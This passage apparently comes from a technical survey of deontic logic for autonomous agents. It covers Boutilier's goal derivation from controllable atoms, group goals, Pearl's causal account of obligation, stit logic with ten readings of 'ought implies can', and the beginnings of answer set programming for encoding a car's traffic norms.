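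Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, adds a mechanical test. The program lists the statement's prime implicants, the minimal combinations of atoms and negated atoms that each make it true. The statement is influenceable if and only if at least one prime implicant contains a controllable atom. It passes the test for controllability if every prime implicant contains a controllable atom and at least one contains only controllable atoms. The second condition is too strict. "The car moves right exactly if an emergency vehicle approaches" has two prime implicants, "e and r" and "not e and not r". Both contain the uncontrollable atom e, so the statement fails the test even though it meets the definition of controllable. Any statement that passes is controllable, but a program should check a statement that fails against the definition before rejecting it.

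### Which beliefs may limit the choice

The agent also needs to know what is good. Boutilier ranks worlds as Hansson did. He writes I(B|A), read "ideally B, given A", when B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. He proves that his logic contains Hansson's system. The ranking can represent a user's wishes, a moral code or a legal one.

He also ranks worlds from most to least normal, because agents have to act on predictions. Suppose a robot knows only that it is cloudy, and its owner most prefers a dry day without an umbrella. If the robot looked only for the best cloudy world, it would pick a dry one and leave the umbrella at home. But if clouds normally bring rain, it should look for the best world that is both cloudy and rainy, where it has the umbrella. *DefDiode* (Tan and van der Torre, 1995) likewise ranks worlds separately by how ideal and how normal they are.

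Boutilier's main example shows why the rule "bring about the best situation consistent with your beliefs" fails even when those beliefs include predictions. An office robot can bring coffee, bring tea and set the thermostat. Its owner likes tea and a warm office on rainy days, and coffee and a cooler office on dry ones. The drink matters more than the temperature, and an unwanted extra drink does no harm.

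| Rank | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | tea, thermostat high | coffee, thermostat low |
| 2 | tea, thermostat low | coffee, thermostat high |
| 3 | no tea, thermostat high | no coffee, thermostat low |
| 4 (worst) | no tea, thermostat low | no coffee, thermostat high |

The robot knows that it is overcast, that the thermostat is low and that there is no coffee or tea. Since an overcast sky normally brings rain, it also expects rain. Only the combination of rain, no coffee or tea and a low thermostat fits these beliefs, so it counts as the best situation consistent with them, even though it has the lowest rank in the table. The robot would therefore conclude that the thermostat ought to be low and that there ought to be no tea. This follows from the theorem I(A|A), which also kept the car in its lane.

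Throwing out all the beliefs would not help. The best worlds overall include a dry day with coffee, and the robot cannot stop the rain. Boutilier's replacement keeps some beliefs and drops others:

1. Add to the known facts whatever normally follows from them.
2. Keep only the uninfluenceable statements among the results.
3. Find the best worlds in which those statements are true.
4. Adopt as goals the controllable statements that hold in all of these worlds.

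He calls the results complete-knowledge goals because the method assumes that step 2 leaves a belief about every uncontrollable atom. For the robot, step 2 leaves "overcast" and "rain". The best worlds where both are true have tea and a high thermostat setting, so the robot makes tea and turns the heating up. It may also bring coffee, since nothing in the ranking counts against it.

Only uninfluenceable beliefs may limit the program's search, because only they will stay true whatever the agent does. If the search were also limited by a belief about the thermostat's setting, the program would never consider worlds with a different setting. The program does need to keep its belief about rain, because otherwise it would plan for weather the agent cannot bring about.

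The order of the first two steps also matters, because a fact that the agent can change may be evidence about one that it cannot. In a thermostat example from the 1993 paper, the owner normally wants the office cool. If the thermostat is high, he probably turned it up himself because he wants it high, unless he stayed at home that morning and the caretaker did it. A robot that finds the thermostat high and knows the owner is at home infers that he wants it low, then sets the reading aside and turns the heating down. If it didn't know he was at home, it would infer that he wanted the office warm and leave the thermostat alone. A robot that discarded the reading before making any predictions would turn the heating down in both cases. The rule linking the reading to the owner's wish must treat the reading as evidence of the wish, not a cause of it, since turning the dial does not change what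 he wants.

This method needs no separate step for influenceable statements, because each one simplifies once the program has a value for every uncontrollable atom. If e is true, "the car violates O(r|e)" is equivalent to "the car does not move right", which the car controls. If e is false, the violation statement is false.

The method gives a clear answer in Arabella's case. She ought to buy a train ticket and call ahead, but she ought not to call if she does not buy one, and she does not buy one. Before he introduces ability, Boutilier takes all the facts as given and concludes that she ought not to call. If buying the ticket is listed as a controllable atom, step 2 discards the fact that she does not buy it, and the answer becomes that she ought to buy it and call. Once the ticket office closes, somebody has to reclassify that atom as uncontrollable, because the method has no step for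 doing so.

### What else the list requires

Boutilier has the designer state a few conditional preferences and fills in the rest of the ranking with System Z, a method that Pearl devised for default reasoning, so the designer does not have to rank every world by hand. System Z places every world as high in the ranking as the stated preferences allow. If the only stated preference is to paint blemished parts, the robot can treat the part's destination as irrelevant. Finding numerical utilities for all the worlds would take at least one question to the user per world, and the number of worlds doubles with each new atom.

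A drawback of using System Z for norms is that once an agent violates one of two independent preferences, the system ignores the other. A car that was already speeding would then have no reason to signal. Boutilier points to variants that avoid this by counting broken rules.

The list raises a circular problem for planning. The agent must know what it can bring about to choose a goal, but finding that out may require looking for a plan, which requires a goal. Boutilier avoids this circularity by treating do(A) as a rough judgment that the agent could find a plan for A without disturbing the other atoms. If the planner later finds that two goals are jointly impossible, it returns that result to the program, which derives new goals. He only outlines this exchange. How often it would fail depends on how well the designer chose the atoms.

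### Acting on predictions that may be wrong

Step 1 treats predictions as certain. Boutilier gives the example of a pedestrian who could save five minutes by running across a freeway. The pedestrian would normally cross safely, so the method discards the worlds in which a car hits the pedestrian, and running is best in the worlds that remain.

He calculates a limit on the resulting loss of utility. Suppose the predictions are wrong with probability at most ε, and Δ is the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. The expected utility of the chosen actions then falls short of the optimum by at most εΔ. If δ is the smallest gap between neighbouring ranks, the chosen actions are at least as good as any that the method rejects whenever (1 − ε)δ ≥ εΔ. With ε = 0.01, Δ can be up to 99 times δ. The guarantee suits the office robot, whose worst mistake is a cold room without tea,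 but it does not cover the case of the pedestrian, because death is far more than 99 times as bad as a five-minute delay.

The rule is also risky when the program has no prediction. In the umbrella example, the outcomes from best to worst are a dry day without the umbrella, rain with it, a dry day with it, and rain without it. If the robot knows nothing about the weather, the best situation consistent with its beliefs is a dry day without the umbrella, so under the rule it leaves the umbrella behind and risks the worst outcome. Boutilier calls this the optimistic strategy, which is suitable when a cooperative agent settles the uncontrollable facts. Under the cautious strategy, the robot compares the worst outcome of each option and takes the umbrella. This makes most sense when an adversary settles those facts, though Boutilier notes that nature is neither cooperative nor adversarial.

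Caution also takes more computation, because a program can build an optimistic choice one atom at a time but may have to compare every combination of actions to find a cautious one. The agent can sometimes avoid the dilemma by finding out more before it acts. An observation is worth making if a possible result would change the choice, as when a call to the weather office could rule out rain. Two observations can also be useful together even if neither would change the choice alone.

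### Changes that cannot be undone

Cholvy and Garion (2003), in *Distribution of Goals Addressed to a Group of Agents*, accept most of this scheme but object to how it treats ability. Under the scheme, an agent that controls the atom "the door is sanded" can make it true or false, so an agent that can sand a door can also "unsand" it.

Their remedy is to list literals instead of atoms, so "the door is sanded" and "the door is not sanded" are separate entries. An agent controls a literal if it can make the literal true when it is false, without changing anything else, and can keep it true when it is already true. A statement is controllable if, from any world where it is false, the agent can make it true by changing only literals it controls. It is influenceable if the agent can do this from at least one such world. The agent no longer needs to be able to make the statement false.

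Whether a fact is fixed depends on its present value. An agent with sandpaper can sand an unsanded door, but once the door is sanded, that fact is fixed. A list of the literals an agent controls also separates the two codes that looked alike in the earlier discussion of fences and killings. The cottage owner controls both "there is a fence" and "there is no fence", but a killer controls "the victim is dead" and not "the victim is alive". A program with such a list will therefore look for ways to remove an existing fence but take a death as given.

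Suppose an agent can sand and lacquer a door, and its user wants the door lacquered if it is sanded, but not otherwise. The door is already sanded. Under Boutilier's classes, both atoms are open, and the only goals that follow are the two conditionals. Cholvy and Garion's program treats the sanding as fixed and derives that the agent should keep the door sanded and lacquer it.

An earlier article by the same authors, from 2001, applied Boutilier's scheme to contrary-to-duty obligations. It used terms from Carmo and Jones to divide the variables an agent controls into fixed and unfixed ones. A controllable variable is fixed if the agent could change it but does not decide to. If the cottage owner is set on keeping the dog, the dog's presence is fixed in this sense, so it can trigger the duty to put up a warning sign. As with Carmo and Jones's logic, the risk is that agents may change their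 duties by making up their minds.

### Groups whose members control different facts

A single agent's list is not enough when several agents share a task. Cholvy and Garion treat a group as controlling every literal that at least one member controls. If one agent controls p and another controls r, the group controls "(p or q) and (r or s)", because each agent can make one half true. The group only influences "(p and q) or (r and s)", which it cannot make true if q and s are both false. Pooling the lists this way assumes that the members can coordinate their choices.

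The group's goals follow as before, from the best worlds consistent with the facts that nobody in the group can change. Dividing these goals among the members also depends on the agents' commitments. For each literal it controls, an agent can commit to achieving it, commit to not achieving it, or make no commitment. A central authority that knows everyone's abilities and commitments then treats the commitments as given facts and works out what each agent should do.

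Their example is a door that should be lacquered and not papered if it is sanded, and papered and not lacquered if it is unsanded. The door starts unsanded and has no lacquer or paper. One agent can apply or remove lacquer, and the other can sand the door and apply or remove paper.

- If neither agent makes a commitment, the group has the goal "either lacquer without paper or paper without lacquer", but neither member gets a task, because the second agent might still sand the door.
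- If the second agent commits itself to not sanding, it should apply the paper and the first agent should leave the door unlacquered.

Cholvy and Garion prove that when a group goal is a single literal, at least one member receives it as a task. A goal with alternatives can go unassigned, as in the door example. A goal can also be assigned more than once, because two agents who control the same literal both receive the task of achieving it.

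In the second case, an agent's own refusal to sand changed what that agent should do. This is harmless here because the preferences allow either finish. If the group preferred a lacquered door outright, sanding and lacquering would both be group goals. A commitment not to sand would contradict those goals, and the paper's rules would then require the agents to revise their commitments. An agent therefore can't cancel a duty by announcing that it won't comply. However, the rules offer no fallback for the other members if the agent keeps refusing.

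The paper works through the door scenarios by hand and assumes that all agents hold the same beliefs about the world. It acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption and that real groups would first have to merge conflicting beliefs.

### Diagnosis and decision

Boutilier's method covers only decision. Van der Torre and Tan also cover diagnosis, the search for past violations, which has to work from incomplete knowledge. Their framework, DIO(DE)2, formalizes reasoning about violations and fulfilled goals, and they add both to an existing preference-based deontic logic.

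In the car example, diagnosis and decision treat the same fact differently. Suppose a recording shows the car moving right, but a van hides where a cyclist might have been. Diagnosis keeps r fixed and tries both values of c. If there was a cyclist, the car violated F(r|c); otherwise, it didn't. A program choosing a lane varies r instead. In Boutilier's terms, diagnosis uses everything the program believes, while decision uses only what remains after step 2.

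Van der Torre and colleagues compared Tan and van der Torre's theory of diagnosis with another that Ramos and Fiadeiro had developed for designing processes in organisations, and found several similarities. Using diagnosis and decision together shows where a program needs information about which variables the agent can set, but the designer still has to supply that information.

### Actions as interventions

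In Pearl's account, the designer draws a causal network, a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. No chain of arrows may lead back to its start. To represent an action on X, the program adds a new variable with an arrow into X and three possible values: make X true, make X false, or idle. When the variable is idle, X depends on its usual causes. Otherwise the action alone determines X. An action can therefore change only X and whatever lies downstream of it.

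This separates doing from observing. Someone who finds the ground wet during a drought has reason to believe it has rained, but someone who waters the ground has no such reason, although the ground is wet in both cases. The arrow runs from rain to wet ground, so making the ground wet has no effect on the rain.

Pearl combines the network with two numerical rankings. The surprise ranking κ gives 0 to every world that is a serious possibility, and each further unit stands for a much smaller order of probability. The utility ranking μ scores worlds as 0 for bearable, with positive numbers for good outcomes and negative ones for bad. His criterion is:

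O(A|C) holds if and only if μ(A; κ_A(ω|C)) > μ(true; κ(ω|C)).

Here ω ranges over worlds. The left side is the expected utility after observing C and then doing A, and the right side is the expected utility after observing C and not intervening.

A conversation between two robots shows how the parts work together. One complains that it is too dark, and the other tells it to push the light switch up. The first replies that the switch is already up, and the second tells it to push the switch down. A normal switch lights the lamp when it is up. A reversed switch, which has a surprise of 1, lights the lamp when it is down.

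1. The lamp is off, so the switch is either normal and down, with surprise 0, or reversed and up, with surprise 1.
2. On the less surprising hypothesis, pushing the switch up turns the lamp on, which justifies the first piece of advice.
3. The news that the switch is already up leaves only the reversed switch.
4. Properties persist unless something causes them to change, so the switch will still be reversed after the robot pushes it. Pushing it down should therefore turn the lamp on.

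The program used the darkness as evidence about the switch, then stopped treating it as fixed because the lamp is downstream of the action. Boutilier's robot used the thermostat reading in the same way, but it relied on the designer's list to identify which facts to drop, while this program uses the arrows.

Pearl's rankings also give a better result in the freeway example, because each unit of surprise cancels one unit of utility. Suppose being hit has a utility of −2 and a surprise of 1, while saving five minutes is too small a gain to count. Running then has an expected rank of −1, compared with 0 for walking to the crosswalk, so there is no duty to run. The calculation assumes that the designer can put surprise and utility on a common scale, an assumption Boutilier had tried to avoid. He credits Pearl with suggesting that his own system could be extended with such a comparison.

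The network alone does not show what an agent can control. In *A Calculus of Pragmatic Obligation*, Pearl applies his criterion to a cloudy day on which being caught in the rain without an umbrella is very bad. It yields the advice to take an umbrella, but also the advice that someone without one ought to stop the rain, since that would prevent the bad outcome. Pearl calls the second piece of advice useless and explains that neither ranking contains information about what a person can control. He would add this information to the network as costly preconditions, which the agent must meet before an action has any effect. The designer still has to specify which variables the agent can set, but does so in the network rather than in a list like Boutilier's.

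### A list or a causal model

The pupil who would rather skip the homework, but cares more about the grade, is a good test of both methods because the pupil can influence the grade but not choose it. If the designer lists the grade as uncontrollable, Boutilier's program holds its predicted value constant and wrongly recommends skipping the homework. If the designer lists it as controllable, the program recommends skipping the homework and getting a good grade, which the planner then finds impossible. Adding a default rule that homework normally brings good grades does not help, because the program makes its predictions from the present situation, in which the pupil has done no homework.

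The list does work if the designer removes the grade as an atom and defines "good grade" as "the pupil does the homework and the exam is fair". The grade is then influenceable. If the exam is fair, the pupil either does the homework and gets a good grade or skips it and gets a bad one, and the first outcome ranks higher. But the definition is a small causal model written as a formula. Boutilier grants that his scheme should ultimately include causal structure, and Pearl remarked that it remained to be seen whether Boutilier's formalism could easily encode it.

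| Method | What the designer supplies | How it treats the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Boutilier | Controllable atoms, preferences, rules about what is normal | Fixed or freely chosen, unless a formula defines it |
| Cholvy and Garion | The same, with literals for each agent, and commitments | As in Boutilier, but an agent may control one direction only |
| Pearl | Causal network, surprise and utility rankings, preconditions for actions | Downstream of both the homework and the exam |

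A list of controllable atoms takes less work to write than a causal network and is easier to check. For a car that only chooses lanes, the list has one entry. Engesser and Ciabattoni's decision problem also starts from a partition of this type. The list's weakness is that it assumes each action changes only one atom. The car's safety, for example, depends on the cyclist's position as well as the car's. A designer can write that dependence as a formula, but every such dependence needs one, and if a formula is missing, the program treats a partly controllable fact as fixed without any warning. A causal network makes the dependences explicit, but it requires more knowledge about the road than a traffic code contains.

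Pearl's account also uses a narrower sense of "ought". It covers requirements that serve an agent's own survival and safety, and leaves out those that come from morality or other people's expectations. To apply it to a traffic code, a designer would have to score each violation as a bad outcome and decide how it compares with a collision. Boutilier's preferences only have to be ranked. A workable design for a norm-governed car would combine a short list of what the car sets directly, a network for working out what follows from those settings, and a separate ranking of violations.

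## What counts as being able to do something?

Boutilier's list and Pearl's causal network both rely on a designer who already knows what the agent can do. This is easy for a car choosing its lane, but harder when other agents choose at the same time, since whether two vehicles collide depends on both drivers. The answer affects an agent's duties because of the principle that ought implies can, which releases an agent from any duty it cannot fulfil. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, trace the principle back to Aristotle and a Roman legal maxim, and find that philosophers mostly argue about which version to accept. (Whether people outside philosophy accept any version is a question for experiments.)

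### One moment as a table

Stit logic takes its name from the phrase "sees to it that". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced it in 1988 to describe how agents' choices shape a future that is still partly open. Its simplest version considers a single moment at which every agent makes one choice. Suppose two warehouse robots, Ada and Ben, stand at a heavy door that opens only if both push:

| | Ben pushes | Ben waits |
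|---|---|---|
| **Ada pushes** | door opens | door stays shut |
| **Ada waits** | door stays shut | door stays shut |

Ada chooses the row and Ben chooses the column. The basic notions of the logic can then be read off the table:

- A statement p is settled, written □p, if it is true in every cell.
- It is possible, written ◇p, if it is true in at least one cell.
- An agent i sees to it that p, written [i]p, if p is true in every cell of the row or column that i chooses.
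- An agent i can see to it that p, written ◇[i]p, if p is true in every cell of at least one row or column open to i.

If chance also plays a part, a cell can contain several outcomes. Then ◇p holds if p is true in at least one outcome of one cell, whereas □p, [i]p and ◇[i]p require p to be true in every outcome of the cells concerned.

Suppose both robots push. The door opens, but neither robot alone sees to it that the door opens, because Ada's row and Ben's column each contain a cell in which it stays shut. Together they do see to it, because their joint choice selects a single cell, in which the door opens. Ada can keep the door shut on her own by waiting, but she needs Ben to open it. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) write that, in general, no single agent's choice determines the future, but each agent can rule some futures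 out.

The logic assumes that agents choose independently, so every choice open to one agent must be compatible with every choice open to the others. If two robots need the same charging socket, a designer can't list "occupy the socket" as an option for both, because they can't both succeed. The designer has to list "try to occupy the socket" instead.

An agent also counts as seeing to anything that is settled. If today is Tuesday, that is true in every row, so whatever Ada does, she sees to it that today is Tuesday. To avoid this, logicians use a "deliberative" version of the operator, which also requires that p could have been false. Its formula is [i]p ∧ ◇¬p, where ∧ means "and".

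### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

In *Ought and agency*, Skibra (2022) contrasts "There ought not be childhood death and disease", which evaluates a state of affairs, with "You ought to keep that promise", which requires an action. Deontic logicians have often assumed that an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be that the agent does it. In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) formalizes this assumption in stit logic and argues that it is mistaken.

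In his gambling example, an agent with $5 can gamble it or keep it. Gambling leaves the agent with either $10 or nothing, and the agent cannot influence which. The best possible outcome is to gamble and win. If what ought to be is whatever holds in the best outcome, it ought to be that the agent gambles. But it does not follow that the agent ought to gamble, since gambling could also lose the $5. The agent can choose only whether to gamble, not whether to win.

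Horty therefore compares choices instead of outcomes, using the notion of dominance from decision theory:

- Choice K weakly dominates choice L if, whatever the other agents do, every outcome K leaves open is at least as good as every outcome L leaves open.
- K strictly dominates L if K weakly dominates L and L does not weakly dominate K.
- When there are finitely many choices, an agent ought to see to it that p if p is guaranteed by every choice that no other choice strictly dominates.

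Neither gambling nor refraining dominates the other, because $10 is better than $5 and $0 is worse. The agent therefore has no duty to gamble and no duty to refrain. Dominance also cannot determine what the two drivers on the one-lane road should do, since the better choice for each depends on what the other does.

Dominance can give Ada a duty to push the heavy door. Suppose an open door is worth 1 and a shut door 0. If Ben pushes, Ada does better by pushing too, and if he waits, her choice makes no difference. Pushing strictly dominates waiting, so Ada ought to push. But if pushing alone strains her motor, waiting is better when Ben waits. Neither choice then dominates the other, so Ada has no duty to push.

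Because dominance ignores probabilities, it can fail to support advice that seems obvious. For example, the pupil gets a good grade only by doing the homework and sitting a fair exam. Suppose the examiner decides independently whether the exam will be fair. Doing the homework is better if the exam is fair, but skipping it is better if the exam is unfair. The pupil therefore has no duty to do the homework, even if 99 out of 100 exams are fair.

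Outcomes also need more than two possible values. Suppose a designer scores each of Jones's histories 1 (good) or 0 (bad), giving 1 only to the one in which he goes and tells his neighbours. Once he has missed his chance to leave, every remaining history scores 0, so neither telling nor keeping silent dominates, and he has no duty to keep silent. Van Berkel (2023) proves a general version of this result in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*. If two agents each have a duty they could violate and there are only two scores, no further violable duty is possible in at least one of two cases: after both comply, or after both fail. He takes this as support for Horty's use of a finer numerical scale.

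### Ten meanings of "can"

Horty's logic contains a version of "ought implies can". If p is obligatory, every undominated choice guarantees p, so the agent can see to it that p. Tautologies are also obligatory in this logic, because every choice guarantees them. Van Berkel and Lyon collected ten readings of the principle from the philosophical literature, most of them weaker or stronger than Horty's. Van Berkel's 2023 thesis later revised some of the results in their paper, which they wrote for a 2020 conference but did not post online until 2026.

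In the table, ⊗ᵢp means "it ought to be the case for agent i that p", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

| Ought implies … | If ⊗ᵢp, then … | In words |
|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | ¬⊗ᵢ⊥ | the agent has no contradictory duty |
| actual possibility | ◇p | p can come true now |
| ability | ◇[i]p | the agent can guarantee p |
| violability | ◇¬p | p can turn out false |
| refrainability | ◇[i]¬[i]p | the agent can choose not to guarantee p |
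| opportunity | ◇p ∧ ◇¬p | p can turn out either way |
| ability and opportunity | ◇[i]p ∧ ◇¬p | the agent can guarantee p, and p can turn out false |
| control | ◇[i]p ∧ ◇[i]¬p | the agent can guarantee p and can guarantee its opposite |
| normative possibility | ⊗ᵢ◇p | p ought to be possible |
| normative ability | ⊗ᵢ◇[i]p | the agent ought to be able to guarantee p |

Accepting one reading often commits a designer to others:

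- Control implies "ability and opportunity", which implies both ability and opportunity.
- Ability implies actual possibility, and so does opportunity.
- Actual possibility implies logical possibility.
- Opportunity also implies violability.

Most of these steps follow directly from the formulas. For example, if a row guarantees p, then p is true in at least one cell, so ability implies actual possibility.

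Violability and refrainability are equivalent. If p is false in some cell, the agent can choose the row containing that cell, and that row does not guarantee p. Conversely, if a row does not guarantee p, p is false somewhere in it. This makes refrainability easier to satisfy than its name suggests. Someone tied to a chair has only one row. If the window might or might not open, that row does not guarantee that it opens, so the person counts as able to refrain from opening it.

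The two normative readings allow a duty to exist when the agent cannot fulfil it, as long as fulfilling it ought to be possible. A car with worn brakes could still have a duty to stop, along with a duty to have working brakes. Van Berkel and Lyon concluded that normative ability implies normative possibility. Van Berkel later found that this depended on a background rule that duties extend to their logical consequences. Without that rule, neither normative reading implies the other, and neither is connected to the other eight readings.

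That background logic also made every tautology obligatory, so requiring every duty to be violable would have caused a contradiction. The requirement was therefore applied only to duties already defined as violable, which van Berkel's thesis calls ad hoc. The thesis uses a weaker logic of obligation in which each reading can be an axiom.

The number of distinct readings also depends on the meaning of "ought". Suppose that whenever p ought to be the case for an agent, the agent ought to see to it that p. We can then infer ⊗ᵢ[i]p from ⊗ᵢp, and applying actual possibility to this duty gives ◇[i]p, which is the ability reading. Opportunity likewise becomes equivalent to "ability and opportunity", and the two normative readings become equivalent to each other. Van Berkel concludes that at most six of the ten readings remain distinct. A designer who writes duties only about what an agent sees to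 therefore has fewer readings to choose from.

In 1962 the philosopher E. J. Lemmon argued that moral dilemmas refute "ought implies can", because someone with conflicting duties cannot fulfil both. Van Berkel replies that the argument relies on another principle, which merges two duties into one. When an ambulance and a cyclist are both present, the car ought to move right and ought not to move right. It can do either, so each duty passes even the control test, and only a combined duty to do both would fail. Van Berkel therefore merges duties only when the agent can fulfil them together. He also changed the joint paper's formula for logical possibility, ⊗ᵢp → ¬⊗ᵢ¬p, which would have ruled out such conflicts.

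### Eclipses, tautologies, windows and doors

The next table shows which duties six of the readings allow when an eclipse may or may not occur and no agent can affect it.

| What ought to be the case | Actual possibility | Ability | Violability | Opportunity | Ability and opportunity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a lunar eclipse | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| The window is open or not open | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
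| The window stays open, but the agent cannot hold it against the wind | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| The window stays open, and the agent can hold it open or leave it to the wind | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The heavy door opens (Ada's duty) | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| The heavy door stays shut (Ada's duty) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The car moves right into a free lane | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

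The eclipse shows why possibility is too weak a test for an agent's duties. Van Berkel and Lyon add that requiring a duty to be violable does not help, because a duty to create an eclipse is easy to violate. On a night when an eclipse is certain, the duty also passes the ability test, because the eclipse occurs in every row. Requiring opportunity as well removes the duty on any night, because astronomy settles in advance whether an eclipse will occur.

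Requiring opportunity also rules out a duty to bring about a tautology, which is true whatever the agent does. The philosopher G. H. von Wright observed that a command to open a window or keep it closed does not really require anything, since the agent will obey it whatever happens. But philosophers disagree about whether an agent must be able to fail to fulfil each of its duties. Elzein (2020), in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, argues that we have little reason to accept that "ought" implies "able not to". The dispute makes little difference to a program choosing an action, because a duty that every option fulfils cannot affect the choice. It matters more to an auditor who wants a complete list of the agent's duties.

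Requiring full control is too strict. It excludes a duty to hold a window open whenever the agent cannot also make sure that the window closes. It also excludes Ada's duty to keep the heavy door shut because she cannot open the door by herself, even though she can keep it shut alone. Van Berkel objects that the control reading leaves out cases where an agent contributes to a good outcome without determining it, as when a group has to coordinate. For one agent's duties, "ability and opportunity" gives the most reasonable answers in the table.

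But even that reading does not distinguish the heavy door from the eclipse. They have the same entries in every column, although Ada can help open the door and can do nothing about the eclipse. The difference appears when we hold Ben's choice constant. If he pushes, whether the door opens depends on Ada, while the eclipse never depends on her choice. In Boutilier's terms, the door's opening is influenceable for Ada, and the eclipse is uninfluenceable. The same test works for the window if the designer treats the wind as another participant, because on a calm day the agent decides whether the window is open.

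Ada's influence over the door is still not enough reason to make her responsible for opening it. If she were responsible, she would violate her duty whenever she pushed and Ben waited. A better design gives the pair a duty to open the door and gives each robot a duty to push, which it fully controls. The design has to state the individual duties separately because, as in the strained motor example, a good joint outcome does not always give either robot a dominant reason to push.

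### Plans and knowledge

Every reading so far concerns a single choice, but agents often need several steps to fulfil a duty. *A Deontic Logic of Knowingly Complying* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) represents ability by plans, which are finite sequences of actions. A plan is "strongly executable" if each step is possible whatever resulted from the earlier steps. In the paper's fire drill example, one permitted plan is to pull the alarm, take the stairs and call the fire brigade, and it always leads to safety. Another plan replaces the stairs with the elevator. This plan is not strongly executable, because the elevator may trap the agent before it can make the call.

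A plan can be strongly executable and still fail to reach its goal. In a fire, the one-step plan "use the elevator" can always be carried out, but it may leave the agent trapped. Areces and colleagues therefore say that a goal is attainable within the norms only if a set of permitted plans leads from every relevant starting situation to the goal and nowhere else. As a counterpart to "ought implies can", they also require at least one permitted plan to be strongly executable in every situation. This requirement is weak, since the plan "keep calm" meets it in the example but doesn't get anyone out of the burning building.

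Their logic also distinguishes being able to comply from complying knowingly. An agent who knows the drill knows to take the stairs rather than the elevator. Another agent may think both are equally good and reach safety only because it happened to take the stairs.

A similar gap appears in stit logic when an agent bets on a hidden coin. If the coin is heads up, the agent can see to it that it wins by betting on heads, even though it does not know which bet to place. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* treats the duty to win as objective. In *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019), the agent even knows that it objectively ought to win, but it has no subjective duty to win because no bet wins in both situations it considers possible.

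### One owner for each fact

A simpler way to represent control is to assign every atom to exactly one agent, who can make it true or false at will. Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge based their Coalition Logic of Propositional Control on this idea. A coalition has the power to make a statement true if it can do so by changing its own atoms while everyone else's stay as they are. In the traffic example, the car owns r, the ambulance driver owns e and the cyclist owns c.

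This definition describes what an agent could achieve given what the others are actually doing. "Can see to it" is stricter, because it requires one choice that works whatever the others do. For example, Boutilier counts "the car moves right exactly if an emergency vehicle approaches" as controllable, but no single value of r makes this statement true for both values of e. So in stit logic, the car cannot see to it that the statement is true if the ambulance driver chooses at the same moment. Boutilier's test is appropriate when the car can observe the ambulance before choosing its lane, and the stit test is appropriate when it cannot.

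Logics of propositional control can also express the stricter notion. *A computationally grounded dynamic logic of agency, with application to legal actions* defines "group G sees to it that p" to mean that G now performs an action after which p is true, whatever the agents outside G do at the same time. The paper proves that an algorithm can determine whether any formula of this logic is satisfiable. Van Berkel notes that no such algorithm exists for ordinary stit logic once it includes choices by arbitrary groups.

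In *A Dynamic Logic of Normative Systems*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues build a logic on actions that assign truth values to atoms. They show that it contains van der Hoek and Wooldridge's logic and can express several notions of ability and capability, and they apply it to a water management case. They report that deciding satisfiability in the basic logic is PSPACE-complete, but Herzig and colleagues later issued an erratum about a PSPACE result in the published version.

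Even without groups, stit reasoning can be expensive. Lyon and van Berkel cite results that deciding formulas of the basic, non-deontic logic is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several, which means that some problems with several agents require more than polynomial time. Their own algorithm for deontic stit logic returns a proof when a formula is valid and a counterexample when it is not. A designer can use it to check which duties an agent has, whether a proposed choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil all of them together. They acknowledge that such methods may be too slow for decisions in real time. (Other researchers have applied a variant of Horty's logic to autonomous vehicles.)

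Assigning each atom to one owner makes reasoning easier, but it leaves out several things that a stit table can represent:

- **Shared facts.** Neither Ada nor Ben can own "the door is open". The designer has to define it as "Ada pushes and Ben pushes", just as the pupil's grade needed a formula in Boutilier's system.
- **Chance.** Once every owner has set its atoms, only one outcome remains. A gust of wind therefore needs an owner of its own, even though it is not an agent.
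- **Limited options.** An agent with two atoms always has four combinations to choose from. Someone betting on a coin has three options (heads, tails or no bet), so the designer needs an extra rule to remove or reinterpret the fourth.
- **One-way changes.** An owner can set an atom back to its earlier value, which is wrong for a door that an agent can sand but not "unsand".
- **Settled facts.** All the agents together can make any consistent statement true, so actual possibility is no different from logical possibility. A jammed window that nobody can open would need a separate constraint.

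These limitations matter little for a car that only chooses its lane. They matter more for a norm about keeping a safe distance from a cyclist, because that norm needs either a formula covering the movements of both the car and the cyclist or a table of their joint choices.

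## How are obligations and choices written as code?

A program for the car has to treat the ambulance as fixed and the lane as a choice. Answer set programming, a form of logic programming, can do both in a few lines. The programmer describes a problem, and a general-purpose program called a solver searches for solutions. The notation has separate forms for facts, choices, limits that no solution may break, and rules that a solution may break with a penalty.

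### Facts, rules and answer sets

A program is a list of rules, each ending in a full stop. A rule without conditions is a fact. Below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
siren.
e :- siren, not parked.
```

The car detects a siren. The program derives that an emergency vehicle is approaching (e) if there is a siren and `not parked` holds. Here `not` is default negation, so `not parked` holds whenever the program can't derive that the vehicle is parked. If the programmer adds the fact `parked.`, e no longer follows. Exceptions to norms require conclusions that can be withdrawn in this way when new facts arrive.

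A solution is called an answer set. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) gives the standard test for one. A set S is an answer set if it satisfies all the rules whose conditions hold in S, and no proper subset of S satisfies those same rules. The program above has one answer set, {siren, e}. The set {siren} fails because the conditions for e hold and e is missing. The set {siren, e, parked} fails because the only rule whose conditions hold in it is the fact `siren.`, which its subset {siren} also satisfies.

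Three more kinds of rule are enough to encode the car's problem:

- A choice rule such as `{ r }.` lets the solver put r into an answer set or leave it out.
- A hard constraint such as `:- left, right.` has no conclusion. It eliminates every answer set in which its conditions hold, here those that place the car in both lanes.
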